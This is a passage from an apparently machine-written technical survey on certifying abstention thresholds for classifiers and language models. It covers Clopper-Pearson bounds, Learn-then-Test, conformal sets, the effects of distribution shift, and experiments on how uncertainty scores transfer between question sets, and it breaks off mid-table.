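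This argument works even if a stricter threshold sometimes has a higher risk, as happened with the ten invented answers earlier. A poor order can reduce coverage but doesn't invalidate the certificate. The candidates and their order must not depend on the labels in the second half, which is why the first half is needed. The first half also helps in choosing where to start, because if the strictest candidate answers only 30 cases, it fails even with no errors, and the procedure certifies no threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) also allows several starting points and divides $\delta$ among them.

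Some scores don't require setting aside the first half of the labelled data. With five rewordings of each question, for example, rephrasing consistency can take only six values, so the candidate thresholds and their order are known before anyone labels a case. All the labelled data can then be used to test them.

### How many labelled answers are needed

With no errors, the sum has a single term, $(1-b)^n=\delta$, and the 90% upper bound is

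$$b=1-0.1^{1/n}.$$

This is 5.10% for 44 answers and 4.99% for 45, so it takes 45 error-free answers to certify a risk of 5%. Certifying a risk of 1% takes 230. The next table gives the number of answers needed to certify 5% when some of them are wrong.

| Errors | Answers needed | Observed risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 158 | 2.5 |
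| 5 | 184 | 2.7 |

Allowing one error raises the number of answers required by 32, and each further error raises it by 26 to 28. Even with 184 answers, the observed risk can be only slightly more than half the target. The gap between observed risk and target narrows with more data, and 1,000 answers can include 40 errors. Only answered cases count, so at 40% coverage, 184 answers require 460 labelled cases in the second half, plus those used to choose the candidates.

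If the developers of the diagnostic agent had fixed its threshold of 0.90 in advance, its 3 errors in 272 answers would give a 90% upper bound of 2.4% on its error rate.

A system can fail the test even when its risk is below the target. If its true risk is 4%, it has only a 16% chance of giving 45 answers without an error, so a test that small would usually fail to certify it at 5%. Cieślak and Czyżewski study the separate problem of showing that no threshold meets the target. In their setup, a vendor claims that at least one rule on a fixed menu meets a required risk and coverage, and an auditor rejects the claim only if every rule fails its own test. The auditor needs no correction for the number of rules, because a true claim has at least one rule that works, and that rule is unlikely to fail. But a larger menu gives a false claim more chances to pass by luck, so refuting it takes more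 labelled cases.

### From binary search to Learn-then-Test

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same binomial bound to choose thresholds for image classifiers. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and runs a binary search, loosening the threshold when the bound is below the target and tightening it when the bound is above. With $m$ cases this takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, or 13 for 5,000 images. They divide $\delta$ by the number of steps because the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances (a union bound).

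An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, used a target error rate of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.1%. With the chosen threshold, the model answered 78.6% of separate test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered.

The binary search uses the labels to decide which threshold to try next. Learn-then-Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, instead starts from a fixed list of candidates. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target, and it certifies the candidate if it rejects that hypothesis. Any standard way of testing many hypotheses at once can then control the overall chance of wrongly certifying a candidate. The ordered procedure above, known as fixed-sequence testing, is one of these.

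Another option is to test all $K$ candidates at $\delta/K$ each, using a union bound. A looser candidate can then be certified even if a stricter one fails, but every test is harder to pass. With the six candidates in the example, each would have to pass at 98.3% confidence instead of 90%. The threshold of 0.85 would fail, and the loosest to pass would be 0.90, so coverage would fall from 38% to 24%.

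Certifying a threshold requires more error-free answers when there are more candidates. Zhou and Wang treated all 200 calibration scores as candidates, which raised the number needed to certify a 5% risk target from 45 to 149. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general but looser bound, would require 1,520. In their simulations, the risk with Clopper-Pearson thresholds never exceeded the target, but with a 5% target the system answered less than 1% of cases on average. With a 10% target and a model that was wrong on 10% of all cases, it answered 54.5%. A system can meet a limit on risk by answering almost nothing, so Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, developed a certificate that also guarantees a minimum share of cases answered.

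Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, tested several bounds on voice-assistant requests. With a 10% limit on errors, replacing a union bound with fixed-sequence testing raised coverage on the MASSIVE dataset from 73.8% to 94.0%. The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the system defers. At 50% coverage, it would allow a selective risk of 20%, meaning that one in five answered requests could be wrong, so the certificate is weaker than one that limits selective risk to 10%.

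An implementation can easily lose the guarantee established by the proof. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove their result using a union bound over a fixed list of thresholds. Their implementation drops the division by $K$ on the grounds that it uses fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm checks every observed score and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones have failed. In the example above, it would choose 0.75. Neither the union bound nor the argument for fixed-sequence testing covers this procedure.

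Dong and Shinnou calibrated and tested on 100 random splits of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with a target error rate of 5% on answered questions. With thresholds set using Clopper-Pearson bounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 57.2% of the test questions on average and was wrong on 4.3% of those. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong on 41% of all questions, the method found no acceptable threshold in any split.

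### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of possible answers. In the common version, each candidate answer gets a score for how badly it fits the case. The calibration set shows how large this score tends to be for right answers, and the cut-off is set near the 90th percentile. For a new case, the method returns every answer that scores below the cut-off. Over many cases, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. (The conformal literature calls this "coverage", which differs from the share of cases answered.)

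The system could then answer when the set contains a single answer and defer otherwise. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a general form of this practice, in which the system defers whenever the set is larger than some limit. The 90% is an average over sets of every size, so it does not guarantee that the single answers have an error rate of at most 10%.

Suppose a system produces sets of possible diagnoses for 1,000 patients, and 900 of the sets contain the right diagnosis. Of the 600 sets with several diagnoses, 580 contain the right one, since a larger set has more chances to include it. The other 400 sets have one diagnosis each, and 320 of those are right, an error rate of 20%. If all 100 misses were in single-diagnosis sets, their error rate would be 25%. In general, when 90% of all sets contain the right diagnosis, the error rate for single-diagnosis sets can be as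 high as 10% divided by their share of all sets.

According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the ordinary guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group, such as the cases with single-answer sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that holds for selected cases, but it compares each new case only with calibration cases that the same rule would select. One can also certify the error rate of single answers by answering only when the set has one member and applying the Clopper-Pearson test to the cases this rule accepts, with different conformal cut-offs as the candidate thresholds.

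### What the certificate guarantees

If $\hat\tau$ is the threshold that the procedure chooses, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{no threshold is certified, or Risk}(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability refers to the random draw of calibration data. If 100 hospitals each drew their own calibration set from the same population, on average at most 10 would adopt a threshold with a true risk above 5%. A hospital could not tell from its calibration results whether its own threshold exceeded that risk.

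This formula counts certifying nothing as a success, which matters when few thresholds can be certified. If only 14 of the 100 hospitals could certify a threshold, 10 of those 14 thresholds could be too risky without violating the guarantee. Something like this may have happened in Dong and Shinnou's tests of Vicuna-13B, another language model. At a 5% target, they obtained a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those splits was 5.5%.

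The risk is a long-run average over answered cases. If the true risk is exactly 5%, the next 100 answers have a 38% chance of including more than five errors. Some kinds of case can also be much riskier than others. When Zhou and Wang applied a threshold certified for a 20% target to AI-generated images, the error rate was at most 2% for images from two of the generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. A group that matters especially needs its own test with enough labelled answers.

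The labels also determine what counts as an error. For open-ended trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its measured similarity to a reference answer was at least 0.6. A certificate based on such labels limits how often answers fail the similarity check, which may differ from how often they are factually wrong.

Finally, future cases must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling old and new cases together would not change the probability of any sequence. The binomial calculation makes the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from one population. Fifty questions about the same patient provide less evidence than fifty about different patients, because the system may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason.

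The model, prompt and sampling settings must stay the same too, since changing any of them can change both the answers and their scores. A larger calibration set tightens the upper bound but doesn't make old cases more like new ones. Zhou and Wang found that certified thresholds can miss their targets much more often than $\delta$ allows on types of cases that were absent from calibration. Reweighting the calibration cases can restore a guarantee, but only under further assumptions.

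### An application to code generation

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to decide which programming tasks a model should refuse. Its system, CodeRefuser, has the model write 64 programs and 64 test cases for each task. It runs the programs and groups those with the same outputs on every test. In one version, it refuses the task if no group contains a large enough share of the programs. The model's tests can be faulty, so before grouping the programs, the system removes tests that make many of them crash and some of those on which the outputs vary most.

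During calibration, the benchmark's own tests show which programs are right. The risk of a task is the probability that three randomly chosen programs are all wrong. If $c$ of $n$ programs are right, this is

$$\binom{n-c}{3}\bigg/\binom{n}{3},$$

or about 12% when half of 256 programs are right. Zhou and colleagues set a tolerance of 20% and a $\delta$ of 10%, and used 60% of each benchmark for calibration.

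On MBPP, a benchmark of nearly 1,000 short Python problems, CodeRefuser met the risk tolerance for the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by refusing about 30% of tasks. Meeting it with a threshold on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own text, required refusing more than 80%. CodeRefuser also targeted its refusals better. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, 73.3% of the tasks it refused for the same model were above the risk tolerance, compared with 24.3% for the best competing method. Averaged over four models and both benchmarks, the improvement was 26.5 percentage points.

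The certificate is weaker than it appears, because the 20% limit applies to the average risk over all tasks and counts refused tasks as having zero risk. If the system refuses 30% of tasks, the average risk over those it accepts can be as high as about 29%. Learn-then-Test also controls only the average, although Zhou and colleagues describe the guarantee as applying to each accepted task. The model may therefore still be very likely to fail on a particular task that CodeRefuser accepts.

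## Why does a threshold fail when inputs change?

A certified threshold keeps its risk limit only for cases like those in the calibration set. When new cases differ, the proportions of easy and hard cases can change, the same score can correspond to a different chance of being right, or the score can stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. The table gives an invented example of each, with 1,000 cases and a target risk of 5%.

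| Situation | Scored 0.9 or more | Scored 0.8 to 0.9 | Risk at threshold 0.8 (%) | Risk at threshold 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 500 cases, 1% wrong | 300 cases, 8% wrong | 3.6 | 1 |
| The mix changes | 200 cases, 1% wrong | 400 cases, 8% wrong | 5.7 | 1 |
| The score changes meaning | 500 cases, 4% wrong | 300 cases, 16% wrong | 8.5 | 4 |
| The ranking is lost | 500 cases, 12% wrong | 300 cases, 12% wrong | 12 | 12 |

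Raising the threshold to 0.9 brings the risk back below 5% when the mix of inputs changes or the score changes meaning. But coverage, which was 80% at calibration, falls to 20% in the first case and 50% in the second. When errors are equally common at every score, every threshold gives a risk of 12%, and only a better score or a better model can reduce it.

If only the mix of cases changes, each score still carries the same chance of error, so a threshold based on how bad an error is relative to a deferral can stay the same. Under Chow's rule, the choice between answering and deferring depends only on the case at hand, not on which other cases arrive. A threshold chosen to meet a target risk has to change, because that risk is an average over all the answered cases.

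### A different mix of cases

Suppose 90% of the cases a system answers are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The selective risk is $0.9\times2\%+0.1\times20\%=3.8\%$. If hard cases grow to half of the answered cases, the risk becomes $0.5\times2\%+0.5\times20\%=11\%$, even though the model would still give any question the same answer with the same score.

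How much a new threshold helps depends on how well the scores separate easy cases from hard ones. If easy cases score 0.95 and hard ones 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 leaves only the easy cases and a risk of 2%. But if both kinds have the same distribution of scores, a stricter threshold removes them at the same rate. A score that used to go with a 3.8% chance of error now goes with 11% because the mix of cases has changed.

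One can calculate the new risk from old labelled cases by weighting them. Let $p(x)$ be how common an input $x$ was in the old distribution $P$, and $q(x)$ how common it is in the new distribution $Q$. The weight is the density ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, use to study risk and coverage together. The selective risk on the new inputs is

$$R_Q(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}[s\ge\tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y\ne y]\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}[s\ge\tau]\bigr]},$$

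where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over the old distribution. The denominator is the new coverage. In the example, easy cases have a weight of $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, and hard cases a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. The numerator is $0.9\times0.56\times0.02+0.1\times5\times0.20=0.11$. Since the example includes only answered cases, the denominator is 1 and the risk is 11%, as before.

The formula works only if the two distributions overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the new distribution also occurred in the old one. Otherwise the weight involves a division by zero, and no old case can represent the new one. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which include no cases of COVID-19. Even with overlap, large weights make the estimate depend on few cases. If the system answered 400 calibration cases,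 the 40 hard ones would carry half the total weight.

The formula also assumes that each input is as likely to get a wrong answer as before. This assumption can fail even if the inputs don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues mention software that detects illegal images, where a new law could change the right answer for an old image. If the images stayed the same, every weight would be 1 and the formula would return the old risk, however many answers the new law had made wrong.

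Real shifts often combine both changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a standard way to split a change in performance into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the outcomes. In the example, moving to an even mix raised the risk from 3.8% to 11%. If the error rate on hard cases also rose from 20% to 30%, the risk would reach 16%. The mix would account for 7.2 points of the total increase, and the new error rate for 5.

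This split still needs overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle unfamiliar inputs by introducing a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both $P$ and $Q$. If $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the error rates on input $x$ before and after the shift, the total change in error is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

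One example is a model that predicts whether people have a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland had more people from groups that were already hard to predict, one could reweight the West Virginia data and refit the model. If similar people had different chances of employment in the two states, one would need new labels from Maryland or additional features. If Maryland had groups that were rare in West Virginia, a survey could target those groups.

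### When the score changes meaning or stops ranking

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created both kinds of change. They used models that sort requests to a virtual assistant into categories, with a target risk of 10%. When they raised the share of requests that fit no category to 30%, the risk at the old thresholds rose to 24.7%. Recalibrating with the known proportions reduced the risk to 6.5%, with coverage of 45.5%.

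They then left the inputs unchanged and turned some of the high-confidence right answers into errors. Reweighting could not help, since the density ratio was 1 everywhere. New labels could help if the change was small. At a severity of 5%, choosing new thresholds on fresh labels brought the risk to 8.7%, but coverage roughly halved, to 51.7%. At 10%, no run could certify any threshold. A stricter threshold removes the answers with the lowest scores, but the new errors had high scores.

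A stricter threshold can increase the risk. Suppose a pneumonia classifier answers 900 familiar cases with scores above 0.90 and gets 2% of them wrong. It also misclassifies 50 tumours, because it has no label for them, and gives them all scores above 0.97. The risk is $(18+50)/950$, or 7.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.97 might leave 400 familiar cases with a 1% error rate, but all 50 tumours would remain, so the risk would rise to $54/450$, or 12%. A test on old data would not reveal the problem, because the score still ranks familiar cases well.

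### More errors or more deferrals

When inputs shift, a system may make more errors at the same coverage or defer more cases at the same risk. The clinic with 1,000 cases a day and 200 review slots illustrates the second problem. Suppose 800 cases are easy, with a 2% error rate, and the 200 hard ones all score below the threshold. The system answers the easy cases, makes 16 errors and refers the rest. If half of the cases become hard, the system answers 500 and makes 10 errors. Its selective risk is still 2%, but it now refers 500 cases to doctors who have time for 200.

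If the doctors had to read all 500 cases, and their error rate depended on the share of cases deferred, as in the earlier example with $h(v)=0.04+0.10v$, that rate would rise from 6% to 9%. They would make 45 errors a day instead of 12, and the clinic's total would rise from 28 to 55, an increase that the system's own risk would not reflect.

If the scores do not reflect difficulty, the clinic still answers 800 cases and refers 200 when the inputs change. But if hard cases rise from 10% to 50% of those answered, errors rise from about 30 to 88 a day at the error rates used earlier. The clinic can count deferrals without labels, but to find these errors it must check answers that nobody was going to review. Such checks can be slow to detect a change. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic, and within 2,000 probes it detected an outcome shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of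 the time.

A threshold compares each confidence score with a fixed number, so a fall in average confidence on unfamiliar inputs prevents errors only if the scores of wrong answers drop below that number. With a threshold of 0.90, scores could fall from about 0.97 to about 0.93 and every answer would still pass, even if the error rate had risen from 3.8% to 11%. The average can also fall because more right answers get low scores, which adds deferrals without removing errors. In the experiment that changed outcomes but not inputs, nothing in the inputs would have lowered the model's confidence. Rabanser and Papernot describe selective classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong" as shift increases.

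### The gap to a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot also break down the reasons why a real system falls short of a perfect one. Their starting point is the perfect ranking described earlier, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is the accuracy of that ranking at coverage $c$ minus the accuracy of the real system at the same coverage. Measured on a finite test set, the gap is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of these five terms:

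| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ | Uncertainty that would remain even for the best possible classifier | Repeated labels, if the uncertainty comes from labelling mistakes |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on the accepted inputs | A more capable model |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases | A score that orders the answers better |
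| $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ | Chance variation in a finite test set | More labelled test data |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$ | Imperfect training, distribution shift and smaller practical effects | Better training, or adapting to the new inputs |

The Bayes term is an average over accepted inputs. If 10% of patients with identical scans are healthy and the rest are ill, even the best classifier is wrong on 10% of those scans. The ranking term compares the cases that the system accepts with the best possible selection of the same size:

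$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c^\star]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c].$$

Here $\eta_h(x)$ is the chance that the model is right on input $x$, $A_c$ is the set of inputs that the system accepts, and $A_c^\star$ is the set of the same size containing the inputs on which the model is most likely to be right. The statistical term is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test cases, so halving the term takes four times as many test cases.

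The last term includes a limit on the damage from shift. It is the largest difference between the old and new averages of any function in a chosen family:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}(c)\le\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[f]\bigr|.$$

This gives a worst case for the chosen family $\mathcal H$, and the actual damage may be much smaller. Rabanser and Papernot put two minor effects under the same heading. A threshold chosen on $m$ validation cases misses its intended coverage $c$ by on the order of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, and the system chooses arbitrarily among cases with tied scores.

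Shift can also affect the other terms. Suppose a model receives only the easy and hard cases, and its scores do not separate the two kinds. In the even mix, its accuracy is 89% when it answers half of the cases. It is also right on 89% of all cases, so a perfect selector would make no errors at that coverage, and the gap is 11 points. Accepting only easy cases would give 98%, so the ranking term is 9 points. The other 2 points come from errors on easy cases. With the old mix of 90% easy cases, the gap at half coverage was 3.8 points and the ranking term was only 1.8. The same scores are now much worse for selecting cases, because the difference in accuracy between a good selection and a random one has grown.

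The sum of the five terms can be well above the gap, because some errors count more than once. In the even mix, the gap is 11 points. The Bayes and approximation terms together already account for all 11, since they cover every error among the accepted answers, and adding the ranking term brings the sum to 20. The terms also interact, because a more capable model often ranks its answers better as well as making fewer errors. The terms are therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for measuring how much each one contributes. A new threshold changes only $c$, so it can move the system to a coverage where the gap is smaller, but it doesn't change the gap at any given coverage.

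### What no rule can guarantee

Some combinations of risk and coverage are out of reach even with complete knowledge of the new inputs. Suppose a manager wants the system to answer at least 80% of cases with a risk of at most 5%. With 90% easy cases, it could answer everything at 3.8%. With an even mix, the best policy answers all the easy cases and as many hard ones as the target allows. If its coverage is $c$, then

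$$0.5\times0.02+(c-0.5)\times0.20\le0.05\,c,$$

which gives $c\le0.6$. No threshold, however well chosen, can reach 80%. Liu and colleagues call the largest achievable coverage the frontier.

In practice, one must also show that the target has been met, and Liu and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even when the target has been met. They assume overlap, a known upper limit on the weights, and an unchanged relation between inputs and errors. If the weights are unknown, no valid procedure can reliably certify both low risk and a minimum coverage in every such population, however large the sample, even when the target is as loose as 50% risk at 50% coverage. Their practical certificate avoids the problem by assuming that the weight is constant within each of a fixed number of groups.

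The limits are stricter when the new inputs can be anything. Suppose they all come from a region with no training examples, where each right answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". On average, half of the system's answers will be wrong, whatever their confidence scores, so it can keep errors rare only by answering very few inputs. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that a system can easily avoid all errors by rejecting every input, or all rejections by answering every input. It is hard to keep both errors and rejections low.

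A threshold fixed in advance can fail on familiar inputs too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds one input that the system accepts and gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. A system that was wrong on one case in a thousand during testing could then be wrong on every case. A new disease could have a similar effect without an adversary, by producing many similar scans.

Seeing the new inputs before deciding which to answer can help, even without labels. Suppose each input is a number, and the right answer is "yes" inside one unknown interval and "no" outside it. If all the training examples are "no", the interval must lie in a gap between them or beyond one end. The system can decline to answer the new inputs in any gap that contains more than $k$ of them, and answer "no" to the rest. It then makes at most $k$ errors, because the interval lies within a single gap.

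Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this idea as PQ-learning. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs to answer. If $f$ is the true rule, the goal is

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S]+\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S\text{ and }h(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term limits deferrals on old inputs. Without such a limit, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains, a system that always abstained would meet the goal. The second term counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including deferred ones, so it is weaker than a limit on selective risk.

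The definition sets no fixed limit on deferrals for new inputs, because all of them might be unfamiliar. Instead, the deferral rate on $Q$ is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the share of easy cases falls from 90% to 50%, the distance is 0.4, so a system that defers 2% of old cases defers at most 42% of new ones. When the distributions overlap, a tighter limit may apply. In this example, no case is more than five times as common as before, so the system defers at most $5\times2\%=10\%$ of new cases.

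Their algorithm, Rejectron, reaches the goal by looking for disagreement:

1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs that the system would still answer.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search.
4. Stop when no remaining classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the new inputs.

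This works because the true rule is assumed to belong to the family. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training inputs because $h$ labels them all correctly. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it should seldom reject new inputs from $P$.

The guarantee takes a lot of data. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, deferrals on $P$ are at most $\varepsilon^*$ and errors on $Q$ at most $2\varepsilon^*$, where

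$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

A linear classifier with nine features has $d=10$. With 100,000 examples of each kind and a $\delta$ of 5%, the limits are 9.9% for deferrals and 19.9% for errors. Without shift, error limits shrink roughly in proportion to $d/n$, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that PQ-learning cannot in general do better than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data under PQ-learning, compared with twice as much without shift.

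Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this penalty by returning to Chow's costs. Their method considers every rule that fits the training labels and chooses deferrals to minimize the highest cost that any of those rules could produce. If an error costs 1 and a deferral costs $r$, the expected cost per new case is at most

$$r\,\lvert P-Q\rvert_{\text{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

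where $\lvert P-Q\rvert_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. With $r=0.04$, a distance of 0.4 and the same linear classifier and sample size, the limit is about 0.02. In the earlier units, where an error costs 100 and a review 4, this is about 2 per case, half the cost of sending everything to a perfect reviewer.

These guarantees hold only if the right answer for each input stays the same. They also weaken if no rule in the family is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the best rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases, the achievable limit on errors and deferrals is on the order of $\sqrt\eta$, or roughly 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. The system must also see a batch of new inputs before it decides which to answer. That is possible for a nightly review of uploaded images, but not for a chatbot, which has to decide as each question arrives. *Learning When to Stop* (2026),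 which extends PQ-learning to sequences of decisions, concludes more generally that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the shift or allowing the system not to act on some inputs.

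## How far do thresholds miss their targets in experiments?

A simple way to measure the effect of shift is to choose a threshold on one set of questions and apply it to another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* with 19 uncertainty scores and two language models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Their questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), NaturalQA (search engine queries) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They chose each threshold on 500 labelled questions, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results of five runs.

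### Moving a threshold between question sets

Bakman and colleagues chose each threshold to catch a given share $r^*$ of the model's wrong answers. If it catches a share $r$ on the test questions, it misses the target by $|r^*-r|$. The average recall error (ARE) is the mean miss over a set of targets $\mathcal R$, here every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

$$\text{ARE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r^*\in\mathcal R}|r^*-r|.$$

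Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the threshold is meant to catch 80% of the errors. If it does, 40 errors get through. If it misses by 0.17, it might catch only 63% and let 74 through, or it might catch 97% and let 6 through, probably by withholding many more right answers. The ARE is the same for both misses. It is calculated only from the wrong answers, so one cannot convert it into selective risk.

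The table gives the ARE on TriviaQA questions for six of the scores. Semantic entropy, degree matrix and eccentricity all compare several answers to the same question. Degree matrix averages the similarity between pairs of answers, and eccentricity measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. Self-Detection rewords the question five times and measures how much the answers vary. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

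| Score | Llama, threshold from TriviaQA | Llama, from NaturalQA | Llama, from GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, from TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, from NaturalQA | GPT-4o-mini, from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Degree matrix | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.142 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
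| Self-Detection | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.096 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |

For Llama on TriviaQA, 17 of the 19 scores had an error below 0.05 when the threshold was also set on TriviaQA. When the threshold was set on GSM8K, the errors ranged from 0.069 to 0.295. P(True) did as well as semantic entropy on matching data, but its error was more than three times as large as semantic entropy's when the threshold was set on mathematics and applied to trivia. A good result on matching data is therefore weak evidence that a threshold will transfer well.

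Bakman and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, applying thresholds from TriviaQA to GSM8K. Only four scores stayed below 0.10 in both directions and for both models: semantic entropy, two versions of eccentricity, and MARS, which weights the probability of each part of an answer by its importance.

Bakman and colleagues tested 16 scores on GPT-4o-mini, since the other three need access to a model's internal states. For ten of the 16, a threshold set on NaturalQA worked better on TriviaQA than one set on TriviaQA itself. Chance may explain much of this. Only wrong answers affect recall, and a model that gets most trivia questions right gives few. With 100 wrong answers to set the threshold and 200 more of the same kind to test it, chance alone produces an ARE of about 0.04. Harder questions yield more wrong answers and therefore a more stable threshold, which can outweigh the effect of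 a small shift. On GSM8K, however, thresholds set on TriviaQA did worse than thresholds set on GSM8K for all 16 scores.

Self-Detection and verbalized confidence had high errors for Llama even without shift, probably because these scores are coarse. Five answers can be split into groups with only seven possible sets of sizes, such as four and one or three and two, so Self-Detection can take only seven values and many answers get the same score. Shift added relatively little error. With thresholds from GSM8K, Self-Detection's error for Llama rose from 0.082 to 0.113, while degree matrix's rose from 0.041 to 0.169. Self-Detection resembles rephrasing consistency, but it measures how much the answers vary instead of how often they match the original one.

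Training a score on the relevant kinds of question did not ensure that its threshold would transfer between them. LARS, a small network that scores answers from their text and probabilities, was trained on 18,000 questions from all three datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, its error on TriviaQA still rose from 0.048 to 0.289 when the threshold came from GSM8K, and its error on GSM8K rose from 0.025 to 0.395 when the threshold came from TriviaQA. LARS may well have learned to rank answers within each dataset without putting scores from different datasets on a common scale.

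Smaller changes to the input, such as typos and earlier chat messages, had little effect on how well most scores ranked answers. Prompts designed to distort the scores harmed the ranking more.

### Certified thresholds under nine shifts

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured selective risk directly in *SHIFT-JEV*. They turned two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, into decision models that choose from a list of options. They fine-tuned both on four familiar tasks: sorting news, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions about a text and answering science questions. They then applied temperature scaling and repeated the process with three random seeds.

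They tested the models in nine shifted environments:

- Three used new tasks: sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, sorting financial tweets into 20 topics, and answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.
- Two changed how common each news topic was.
- One contained requests to a virtual assistant, half of which fitted only the option "none of the above".
- Three changed the answer options for familiar questions by rotating their order, rewording them or adding a near-duplicate of an option.

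Nine environments and three seeds gave 27 tests per model. Most of the thresholds came from the fixed-sequence procedure with Clopper-Pearson bounds, with target risk and $\delta$ both set to 10%. The calibration data combined the familiar tasks with two others chosen to stand in for unknown shifts. The conformal method answered only when its prediction set contained a single option.

| Model | Rule | Tests above the 10% target | Mean coverage (%) | Mean selective risk (%) |
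|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Highest probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 43.4 | 16.0 |
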